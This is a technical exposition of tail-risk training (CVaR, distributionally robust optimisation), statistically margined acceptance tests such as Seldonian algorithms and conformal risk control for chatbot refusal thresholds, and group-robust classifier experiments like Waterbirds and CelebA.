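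*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 11 for Model A and 2.5 for Model B, which reverses the ranking. At $\alpha = 0.2$, A's worst fifth consists of one case with a loss of 11 and one with a loss of 1, so its CVaR is 6. Model B has the lower CVaR at every $\alpha$ below two-thirds. CVaR equals the mean when $\alpha$ is 1 and approaches the largest possible loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

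The quantile and the tail average can differ greatly in practice. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, analyses 100,000 modelled outcomes for earthquake damage around Vancouver over the next 50 years. The 90% quantile is 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, which a rich region could probably absorb. The average over the worst 10% is 28.92 billion, and the largest outcome is 373 billion. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe a hedged portfolio whose 95% quantile is a gain, but whose average result in the worst 5% of cases is a loss nearly six times as large as that gain.

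### A formula for training

To compute CVaR directly, one would find the quantile and then average the losses beyond it. This is awkward during training because the quantile moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev solved the problem with a formula that does not require the quantile in advance:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(L-\eta)_+\bigr] \right\},$$

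where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Royset reads $\eta$ as money that a firm sets aside before it knows its loss. Any loss beyond this reserve counts at $1/\alpha$ times its size. Adding one dollar to the reserve costs a dollar and saves $1/\alpha$ dollars whenever the loss exceeds $\eta$, so the average saving is $P(L>\eta)/\alpha$. The extra dollar is worthwhile as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of losses exceed the reserve. In terms of calculus, the derivative of the expression in braces is

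$$1 - \frac{P(L>\eta)}{\alpha},$$

which is zero when exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of cases lie above $\eta$. The best $\eta$ is therefore the quantile loss level. At that point the second term in the formula is the average excess over $\eta$ among the worst cases, and adding $\eta$ gives their average loss.

For Model A at $\alpha = 0.1$, the expression is 20 at $\eta = 0$, 11 for every $\eta$ from 1 to 11, and 12 at $\eta = 12$. The minimum, 11, is the CVaR, and the smallest $\eta$ that reaches it is the quantile, 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev's proof assumed a continuous distribution of losses, but their later paper *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers discrete cases like this one. When several cases tie at the quantile, averaging the losses above it may not give the CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.2$, A's losses strictly above the quantile average 11 and those at or above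 it average 2, but the CVaR is 6, because the worst fifth includes only some of the tied cases.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that minimising the expression over the model and $\eta$ together gives the model with the lowest CVaR. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is the joint problem. Neural network losses are not convex in this way, but gradient methods still apply. At each step, the training program computes the losses on a batch of examples, ignores those below $\eta$, and multiplies the gradients of the others by $1/\alpha$. It raises $\eta$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses exceed it, and lowers $\eta$ if fewer do.

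A small $\alpha$ makes this inefficient. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and batches of 32, about 72% of batches contain no case from the tail, so the model learns nothing from them. Royset mentions larger batches and a lower $\eta$ as partial solutions. The formula also has a kink where the loss equals $\eta$. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022) remove it in *Superquantiles at Work* with a smooth approximation that suits standard training software.

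Laguel and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small regression problem in which 80% of the points follow one curve and 20% follow another. Training on CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered the 95th percentile of the absolute errors from 24.00 to 17.83, but it made most errors larger and raised the mean error from 7.23 to 10.62.

Developers can also use CVaR as a constraint, minimising the average loss while keeping CVaR at or below a limit $\tau$. This is closer to an engineer's reserve than making tail losses as small as possible. Since CVaR is never below the quantile, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases can exceed $\tau$. A limit on the quantile alone is weaker. With $\tau = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, Model A would meet it despite its loss of 11.

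### Choosing α chooses an uncertainty set

CVaR is what DRO minimises when the only restriction on the set is a cap on how far each case can be reweighted. To see why, give each case $i$, with probability $p_i$, a weight $w_i$, and look for the weights that make the average loss as high as possible:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_w \sum_i p_i w_i L_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i p_i w_i = 1.$$

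The most harmful weighting gives the maximum weight to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original cases, which then account for all the probability. For Model A at $\alpha = 0.2$, the maximum weight is 5. The bad case's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the other nine share the remaining 0.5, and the average loss is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 1 = 6$, as before.

The uncertainty set therefore contains every distribution that raises no case's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Royset describes a decision maker who trusts the probabilities completely but dislikes bad outcomes, and so minimises CVaR. This person makes the same decisions as someone who cares only about averages but suspects that the probabilities are wrong by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$.

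Developers can use this to choose $\alpha$. If they fear that fog could become four times as common as in the training data, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 covers the change. Laguel and colleagues describe a similar choice for a model trained across many people's phones. A new user's data may resemble a mixture of the existing users' data in different proportions. CVaR over the phones' losses with a tail fraction of $c$ covers the new user if the mixture gives no existing user more than $1/c$ times their normal weight.

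CVaR also bounds the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases, even if nobody has identified the group. But the set of distributions it covers includes some very unlikely ones. Making foggy images four times as common raised the image classifier's error rate from 3.4% to 7.6%. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the classifier's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ is higher, at $3.4\%/0.25 = 13.6\%$, because the worst distribution makes the misclassified images four times as common.

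With zero-one loss, CVaR is the error rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. Below that cap it ranks classifiers exactly as the error rate does, so a tail objective can change the choice of classifier only if the loss takes more than two values. The usual training losses do, since they penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

### Coherent measures and dominance

Financial mathematicians have asked what any reasonable measure of risk should satisfy (here "risk" covers any single number that summarises a distribution of losses, not only its mean). They use the term *coherent* for a measure with these properties:

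- a certain loss counts at its face value
- doubling every loss doubles the measure
- an option whose loss is never higher than another's, whatever happens, does not get a higher score
- a mixture of two options scores no worse than the same mixture of their scores

CVaR has all four, but the quantile lacks the last, so minimising it can discourage people from spreading their risks. In Royset's example, an investor divides a million dollars between two independent instruments, each of which loses twice the stake with probability 10% and otherwise gains an amount equal to the stake. Minimising the 90% quantile puts all the money into one instrument, with a 10% chance of losing 2 million. Minimising CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ splits the money equally and reduces that chance to 1%.

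The mean plus two standard deviations, another common way to add caution, fails the third property. In an example adapted from Royset, one model has a loss of 0 or 2 with equal probability. A second model has a loss of 1 when the first has 0, and 2 when the first has 2. The first model is never worse, but it gets a worse score, 3 against 2.5, because the standard deviation penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones.

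*Spectral* risk measures are a broader family of coherent measures that average the quantiles of the loss, with weights that never decrease as the quantiles get worse. The mean weights all quantiles equally, while CVaR gives no weight to the best $1-\alpha$ and a constant weight of $1/\alpha$ to the rest. A developer who finds this cutoff arbitrary can let the weight rise gradually instead. A single quantile is not a spectral risk measure, because it gives no weight to the quantiles worse than itself.

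The choice of measure makes no difference when one model has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another, meaning that at every threshold, its loss exceeds the threshold no more often than the other's. Its mean, all its quantiles and all its spectral measures are then at least as good; Rockafellar and Uryasev credit Pflug with the proof for CVaR. Neither Model A nor Model B dominates the other, because A's loss exceeds 2 in only one case in ten while B's always does, but only A's ever exceeds 10.

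Tail training doesn't have to increase losses on ordinary cases. *Superquantile-based learning* (2022) compares it with average-loss training on several datasets and reports that, for each dataset, some tail fraction shifted the whole histogram of losses downwards, which amounts to dominance. That fraction was 0.2 on one dataset and 0.7 on another, so developers would have to find it by trial. Some methods for training language models instead impose dominance as a constraint on harm.

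### Blending the tail with the mean

A common compromise is to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[L] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L),$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0, which gives average-loss training, to 1, which considers only the tail. This is a spectral measure too. For Model A at $\alpha = 0.1$ it equals $2 + 9\lambda$, so Model B is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/18. A weight of 6% on the tail can therefore reverse a decision when $\alpha$ is small.

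Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use this objective to steer diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. They leave the trained model unchanged and alter the sampling, penalising departures from the model's usual output. For a fixed $\eta$, the problem reduces to ordinary steering with a modified loss, so existing samplers work. It then remains to find the best $\eta$. This search can have several local minima, so Liang and Yu add a quadratic term that pulls $\eta$ towards a chosen value.

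Their guarantee limits the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, between the images their sampler produces and those an ideal sampler would produce for the same regularised objective. With high probability the distance is at most

$$\frac{e^{(u-l)(1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha)/k}}{2k}\,\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_v \;+\; \frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon_\eta}{4k\alpha}.$$

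Here costs lie between $l$ and $u$, $k$ is the strength of the penalty for straying, $T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_\eta$ is the error in the threshold, and $\varepsilon_v$ is the error in the estimates that guide the sampler. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon_\eta^4$ for the threshold and $1/\varepsilon_v^2$ for the estimates.

Because of the exponential, the bound is useful for small tails only if $\varepsilon_v$ is very small. If $u-l$, $k$ and $\lambda$ are all 1, the factor in front of $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_v$ is about 74 at $\alpha = 0.2$, about 11,000 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and over 240 million at $\alpha = 0.05$. The theorem also assumes that a simple linear estimator can represent the guiding values and that the program samples exactly from the steered distribution, which practical samplers only approximate. It bounds only how close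 the output is to that of the ideal sampler, which may still produce images with high loss.

The experimental results look better than the bound. On synthetic data with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the average cost of the worst fifth of samples fell from 1.343 under ordinary steering to 1.017, and the mean cost fell from 0.706 to 0.587. For Stable Diffusion's pictures of cats, both the mean and the tail improved on a compressibility score and improved slightly on an aesthetic score.

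Liang and Yu warn that the objective does not guarantee a better mean. One likely contributor is that the tail objective gives costs above $\eta$ five times the weight, so it steers the model harder at the same penalty strength. They do report a better trade-off between tail costs and closeness to the original model at several penalty strengths.

### The cost in data

An estimate of CVaR depends mainly on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the largest losses, which is 100 examples out of 10,000 when $\alpha = 0.01$. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that if losses lie between 0 and $B$, the unavoidable error in estimating CVaR from $n$ examples is of order $B/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. The corresponding error for a mean is of order $B/\sqrt{n}$, so estimating CVaR for a 1% tail takes about 100 times as much data as estimating the mean to the same accuracy.

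Losses without an upper bound make matters worse. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of $L^p$ is finite for some $p$ between 1 and 2. The excess CVaR of the trained model is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p},$$

ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the models, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. Halving $\alpha$ thus requires eight times the data if $p = 1.5$ and four times if $p = 2$, compared with twice the data for bounded losses.

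Individual examples can also affect the CVaR estimate more than they affect the mean. Mansouri proves that changing one example can move the estimated CVaR by $B/(n\alpha)$, which is $1/\alpha$ times as far as it can move the mean. This is a particular problem for privacy, because a method that hides each person's contribution must add noise in proportion to how far one example can move the estimate, and the people in the tail are often unusual cases or members of minorities.

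Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example in which one of two models clearly has the lower true CVaR, yet adding or removing a single observation can change which model is chosen from the data. The chance that a dataset is this sensitive shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. With $p = 1.5$, a hundred times as much data makes it only about ten times smaller.

They trace much of the instability to the threshold. If 9.9% of Model A's cases were bad instead of 10%, the 90% quantile would be 1, and if 10.1% were bad, it would be 11. CVaR would barely change, but which cases count as the tail can change abruptly when few losses lie near the threshold.

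Mislabelled examples are a more ordinary danger. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training labels are wrong and $\alpha = 0.05$, so the tail is the 50 examples with the highest losses. A good model will have high losses on the ten mislabelled examples, so they may make up a fifth of the tail, and training will push the model to reproduce the wrong labels. In *Superquantile-based learning*, tail training improved the worst test losses except on one dataset when the tail fraction was 0.1 or less. Sampling noise or bad labels may explain that exception.

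### Attempts to repair the tail

The simplest remedy is to remove outliers from the data first, and Laguel and colleagues explicitly assume this has been done. The tail is small, so people can often inspect it by hand.

An automatic alternative, DORO, discards a set fraction of the highest losses during training and applies CVaR to the rest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives an example where DORO discards the wrong points. The task is to estimate the centre of a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. Because $d$ is large, nearly all the good points lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the true centre. An adversary places 10% of the data at a single point, also at distance $\sqrt{d}$.

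The ordinary average shifts a tenth of the way towards the false point. It is then about $0.9\sqrt{d}$ from the outliers and slightly more than $\sqrt{d}$ from most good points. The outliers therefore have lower losses, so the method keeps them and discards good points. The next estimate probably moves closer to the outliers.

Mulumudi and colleagues propose dividing the data into blocks, capping extreme losses, estimating the objective in each block and taking the median of the estimates. The median prevents a few corrupted blocks from moving the result far. They prove that this works even when an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the data, though the corruption adds an unavoidable error that grows with that fraction. But the procedure is practical only for models with few parameters. Capping losses without the blocks is compatible with gradient training, but a low cap would hide how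 severe the worst losses are, which CVaR is supposed to measure.

In all these methods, a high loss may come from a wrong label or from a rare patient whom the model fails, and the loss alone does not distinguish them. Removing too few high-loss examples trains the model on wrong labels, while removing too many takes away the protection for rare patients. Blending in the mean, or choosing a larger $\alpha$, reduces the influence of both wrong labels and rare patients.

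### Harms that are not in the data

Like any reweighting, CVaR cannot add cases that are missing from the training data, and a harm may be missing because the sample is small. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no examples of it. The CVaR computed from that sample cannot exceed the largest loss in it, however small $\alpha$ is.

A harm may also occur in the data without affecting the loss. If the loss counts only wrong diagnoses, a correct diagnosis that came too late to help is scored as a success and never enters the tail. Before a tail objective can give these harms any weight, developers have to collect or simulate the missing cases and define a loss that increases when the harm occurs.

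## Theory: setting a threshold with a statistical margin

Worst-case and tail objectives build the safety margin into training. Developers can instead train a model for average performance and build the margin into the test it must pass before use. They set a limit τ, measure the model's risk (its average loss) on cases not used in training, and accept the model only if the measured risk plus an allowance for error is at most τ. The same approach can set a single threshold, such as the harm score above which a chatbot withholds its answer.

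### The allowance for sampling error

Suppose a chatbot's answers to a set of test prompts have an average cost of −0.05, with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is τ = 0. The average is below the limit, but another sample of prompts would have given a different average. An *upper confidence bound* adds an allowance large enough that the true value exceeds the total with probability at most δ. For large samples the usual test is

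$$\text{mean} + z_\delta\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \;\le\; \tau,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $z_\delta$ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With 400 prompts the allowance is 1.645/20 = 0.082. The bound is then 0.032, and the developers reject the model. With 1,600 prompts and the same average, the allowance is 0.041, the bound is −0.009, and the model passes. Four times the data halves the margin.

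Extra data mostly help good models pass. A model exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time with either 400 or 1,600 prompts. A model whose true average cost is −0.05 should pass, but it does so only about 26% of the time with 400 prompts and 64% with 1,600. It needs about 3,400 prompts for a 90% chance of passing.

This formula assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a few rare answers are extremely harmful. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, a common version of Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. This allowance is valid at any sample size, but it does not depend on how much the losses vary. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares it with the allowance from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the measured variance. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's allowance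 is 3.9 percentage points. Bernstein's is 1.3 points for a data-extraction task with a variance of 0.007, but 4.5 points for a trivia task with a variance of 0.241.

When errors are simply counted, the true error rate has an exact upper bound. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide when a model should answer. At δ = 0.05, a model with no errors in 10 cases could still have a true error rate of up to 26%, and one with no errors in 30 cases could have a rate of up to 9.5%.

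All these bounds apply to a model chosen before anyone looks at the test data. If developers test 20 models that are all exactly at the limit, each on its own sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the bound into the training procedure. They call such procedures Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a failure probability δ and a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, for which any value above zero is unacceptable. If $a(D)$ is the model that algorithm $a$ produces from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

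$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability refers to the data. If many teams collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most a fraction δ of them should expect to end up with an unacceptable model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, find the model that performs best among those likely to pass the later test. This makes the constraint pessimistic, because a model that only just satisfies $g \le 0$ here would probably fail.
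3. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that one model.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split avoids the problem of testing many models, because developers test only one on the second part of the data. They lose this protection if they rerun the procedure on the same data until a model passes.

An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the algorithm must be allowed to return no solution because there may be too little data to show that any model is acceptable. When that happens, the owners of an existing system can keep using it, although the guarantee does not cover that system. The framework may not be suitable where a decision is unavoidable and there is no fallback. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would meet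 the definition, so the guarantee alone does not make an algorithm useful.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's grades on average and underestimated women's. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. In a related task they imposed five definitions of fairness in turn. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five, with little loss of accuracy. Two existing fairness methods each failed at least one.

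Another experiment adjusted the insulin doses of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm's reward penalised low blood sugar, but the algorithm often chose dosing rules that made it more common. It picked the rule with the best estimated reward, which probably favoured rules whose estimates were too optimistic. The Seldonian algorithm did not make low blood sugar more common in any of 200 trials, and it could improve on the original rule with one to five months of data.

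The amount of data affects how often the algorithm finds no solution, so Thomas and colleagues report this frequency as curves. They conclude that their classifiers needed only a reasonable amount of data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports a less favourable result for Shifty, a Seldonian method for populations whose make-up changes. At some settings, Shifty found no solution in 5 of 10 runs. Researchers have since applied a similar safety test to the training of language models.

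### Conformal risk control

A smaller allowance is possible when only one threshold has to be set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the example of software that marks the pixels of a scan that may belong to a polyp. Raising the threshold $\lambda$ makes it mark more pixels. The loss is the fraction of the polyp that it misses, so a more cautious $\lambda$ never increases the loss. Let $B$ be the maximum loss and $\hat R(\lambda)$ the average loss on $n$ *calibration cases*, which are labelled cases set aside for choosing the threshold. The rule is to pick the least cautious $\lambda$ for which

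$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \;\le\; \tau.$$

To see why this works, suppose the developers also had the next case. They could find the least cautious threshold $\lambda'$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most τ. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, then the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Its expected loss at $\lambda'$ therefore equals their average loss, which is at most τ.

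The next case's loss is unknown, so the rule uses the worst possible value, $B$, in its place. This never lowers the average, so the rule's threshold is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. Extra caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss on the next case is still at most τ.

With $B = 1$, τ = 0.05 and 99 calibration cases, the measured risk must satisfy $(99\hat R + 1)/100 \le 0.05$, so it can be at most 4/99 ≈ 0.0404. With 9 cases, the imagined loss alone contributes 1/10, so no threshold passes even if every measured loss is zero. At least 19 cases are needed. When no threshold passes, the rule uses the most cautious setting, which here means marking the whole scan. The theorem assumes that this setting always meets the limit.

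The allowance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of a confidence bound. With 999 cases, the measured risk can be as high as 4.9%. If the losses have no shared jumps, the expected loss is also close to the limit, at least $\tau - 2B/(n+1)$. In the polyp experiment, with a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration cases, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

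### An average guarantee or a probable one

The allowance is so small because the guarantee is only an average over possible calibration sets. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the rule specifies no failure probability, so any single calibration set may produce a threshold whose risk is above τ. For example, suppose each loss is 0 or 1, the scores have no ties, and the model's risk would exceed the limit without a filter. With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the chosen threshold's true risk is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 8% for about 9%.

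*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers the stronger guarantee that the true risk is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Developers list the candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, they compute a *p-value*, an upper bound on the chance of seeing losses this low if the threshold's true risk were above τ. They accept the thresholds with small enough p-values. If there are none, the method returns no threshold.

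The cut-off for the p-values must account for the number of thresholds tested. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing δ by that number. With 4,000 cases and δ = 0.1, correcting for 1,000 thresholds increases Hoeffding's allowance from 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. *Fixed sequence testing* avoids this increase. Developers test the thresholds in a set order, usually from the most cautious to the least, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. A bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

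The stronger guarantee requires a larger margin. With τ and δ both at 5%, this is how many errors each method allows:

| Calibration cases | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test, exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no threshold passes |
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 38 |

A company that recalibrates a filter every week might reasonably accept a guarantee that holds on average, because good and bad weeks offset each other. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the threshold for years has more reason to choose the high-probability guarantee. Neither guarantee limits the loss on an individual case.

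Learn then Test also works when a stricter threshold can increase the risk. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets one wrong, an error rate of 10%. If a stricter threshold removes five of the correct answers, the error rate among the remaining answers is 20%. Conformal risk control has no guarantee for a risk that can rise in this way, and its expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) works out an exact case with 25 calibration examples, in which a published rule for choosing thresholds has an error rate of 20.8% against a limit of 20%.

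If the loss sometimes rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, one fix is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This adds little unnecessary caution when such rises are rare and small. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead lowers the limit on expected loss by an allowance for the largest estimation error among all the candidate thresholds.

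### Several thresholds at once

A chatbot may have several filters, and testing every combination of settings takes a lot of data. Three filters with 100 settings each have a million combinations, and the Bonferroni correction would divide δ among all of them. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ranking the filters. The first score above its threshold decides what happens to an answer, and each intervention carries a penalty, such as the inconvenience of a refusal. The provider sets a budget for each filter, which is the highest average penalty the provider will accept, and the algorithm makes the filters about as strict as the budgets allow.

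The first threshold comes directly from the conformal rule. The second is harder to set because the first filter determines which answers reach the second filter, and the first threshold is an estimate. MultiRisk therefore sets the second threshold as if the first filter let slightly more answers through than it does, and sets later thresholds the same way. If the cases are exchangeable and the penalties are bounded, every average penalty stays within its budget.

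These budgets limit only refusals and other interventions, so the margin protects the chatbot's usefulness. A provider who wanted to cap the harm done by the answers that get through would need a different constraint.

Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk on answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. Two scores measured different kinds of harmful content, and a third measured how improbable the answer was under the model. If any score exceeded its threshold, the user got a refusal. The aim was to minimise the total unhelpfulness of the released answers. Over ten random splits, MultiRisk kept the penalties close to their budgets and had lower total unhelpfulness than three versions of Learn then Test.

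The comparison is less decisive than it looks. A withheld answer adds nothing to the total, so stricter filtering always lowers it, and the comparison largely favors whichever method uses more of its refusal budgets. Learn then Test also had smaller budgets, because Joshi and colleagues compared its high-probability guarantee with an average one by assuming that the penalty reaches its maximum whenever the high-probability guarantee fails. At δ = 0.05, this assumption cuts a budget of 10% of the maximum penalty to about 5.3%. The Bonferroni correction made Learn then Test even more conservative.

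With 500 calibration cases, a simpler version of MultiRisk without the allowances did almost as well. The allowances matter when data are scarce and some penalties are huge. In a simulation with 20 calibration cases, a budget of 0.23 and a 1% chance of a penalty of 90, the simpler version's average penalty was 0.67. MultiRisk's was zero, but only because its allowance of 90/21 exceeded the budget, and it therefore set the threshold so high that the filter never acted.

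### Refusals that no method can avoid

A better bound can reduce the margin, but it can't make a weak model meet a strict limit without refusing some cases. Suppose a model errs on a fraction $\mu$ of all cases, and the error rate among the cases it answers must be at most τ. If it answers a fraction $p$, the errors among its answers make up at most $\tau p$ of all cases, and the refused cases can contain at most $1-p$. Hence $\mu \le \tau p + (1-p)$, and the share of refusals must satisfy

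$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

Kotte calculates that to keep the error rate among answered cases to 10%, a model that is wrong 24% of the time must refuse at least 15.6% of cases, and one that is wrong 42% of the time must refuse at least 35.6%. A model can achieve these minimums only if its score ranks every wrong answer below every right one. In tests of six open-weight language models on eight datasets, few combinations met strict limits. Out of 716, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, Bernstein's 72 and a method based on sequential betting 80.

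### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The statistical margin covers only sampling error, and it shrinks toward zero as the data grow. For example, the classifier errs on 3.4% of images when 5% of them show fog. A test on 10,000 such images gives an upper bound of about 3.7%, which is below a limit of 5%. If the share of foggy images then rises to 20%, the error rate rises to 7.6%. A statistical margin thus corresponds to the quantiles in the partial safety factor rule, which account for measured variation. It does not include the additional factors that engineers apply to those quantiles.

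*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that when the distribution shifts, the expected rate of wrong answers rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is 0.02, a limit of 5% becomes 7%. But the distance is rarely known in practice, and it can be large.

Even a change in prompt wording can void a guarantee. Salem and colleagues restored theirs after such a change by recalibrating, which requires a new set of labelled cases.

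If developers know how the mix of cases will change, they can reweight the calibration data. Let $w_i$ be how many times more common cases like case $i$ will be, and $w$ the same ratio for the new case. The conformal rule becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + wB}{\sum_i w_i + w} \;\le\; \tau.$$

If the share of foggy images rises from 5% to 20%, each foggy image has a weight of 4 and each clear one 0.84. Suppose 5 of 99 calibration images show fog, and the limit is again 5%. For a new foggy image, the rule allows one error on a clear calibration image and none on a foggy one. Without the shift, it would allow four errors of any kind. The margin grows because only five calibration images represent a fifth of future cases.

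This correction assumes that the error rate on foggy images stays the same and that the weights are known. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) deals with weights that have no upper limit and must be learned from data. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it. For language models, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that are closer in meaning to the new prompts. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, this method's sets of candidate answers included the right answer more reliably than the standard method's.

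Developers who know only a range for the new mix of demographic groups can test a model against every mix in that range. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), Giguere and colleagues extended the Seldonian safety test to do this. Their upper bound has to hold for known shares of each group, or for any shares within stated intervals. Otherwise, the algorithm returns no model. The intervals act as an uncertainty set, so the test allows for both sampling error and a change in the population.

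Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group of questions, so that changes in the mix of questions matter less. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix changed. With group thresholds, two models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of the two models declined every question.

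*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for language models that make decisions under shift. With a Learn then Test threshold set from ordinary data, the system did not violate the 5% limit in any of 27 tests, but it answered only 1.4% of cases. With a threshold set from pooled data, it answered 50% of cases but violated the limit in 6 of the 27 tests.

In *adaptive conformal inference*, the system adjusts its threshold during use, after each case, based on whether its answer was right. This requires someone to keep checking answers. The method also controls only the average risk over the long run, not the risk at any given time. In Kotte's experiments with gradual change, fixed thresholds missed the target in 60% of configurations and adaptive thresholds in 4%.

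Fixed and adaptive thresholds both usually failed after sudden changes. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's error rate was above the limit, fixed thresholds failed in 14 of 16 transfers, and so did adaptive ones at every adjustment speed tried. A monitor that received the correct answer for every input, including the refused ones, did not certify a threshold in any of the 16 transfers.

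## Experiments on classifiers: rare groups, new domains and altered inputs

Developers can prepare a model for changes in the mix of cases by training it on a worst-case or tail loss, instead of resetting a threshold after each change. Image and text classifiers are convenient for testing this because researchers can count the errors on a rare group, on images from a new camera or on slightly altered pictures.

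### Three datasets with a rare group

Most later work on rare groups builds on an experiment in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019). The experiment used three tasks in which a misleading feature usually accompanies one of the answers. A classifier that relies on the feature does well on average but badly on cases where the feature appears with a different answer.

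In Waterbirds, classifiers distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds, and most of the waterbirds appear over water. In CelebA, they identify blond hair in pictures of celebrities, and 94% of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, they decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the contradictions often contain "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing".

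Each combination of an answer and a value of the misleading feature forms a group, so the first two datasets have four groups and the third has six.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | blond men | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | sentences that follow, with a negation word | 1,521 |

Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

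Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on general images or text for each task, once with the average loss and once with group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each update to the model by the weight of the group it came from. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

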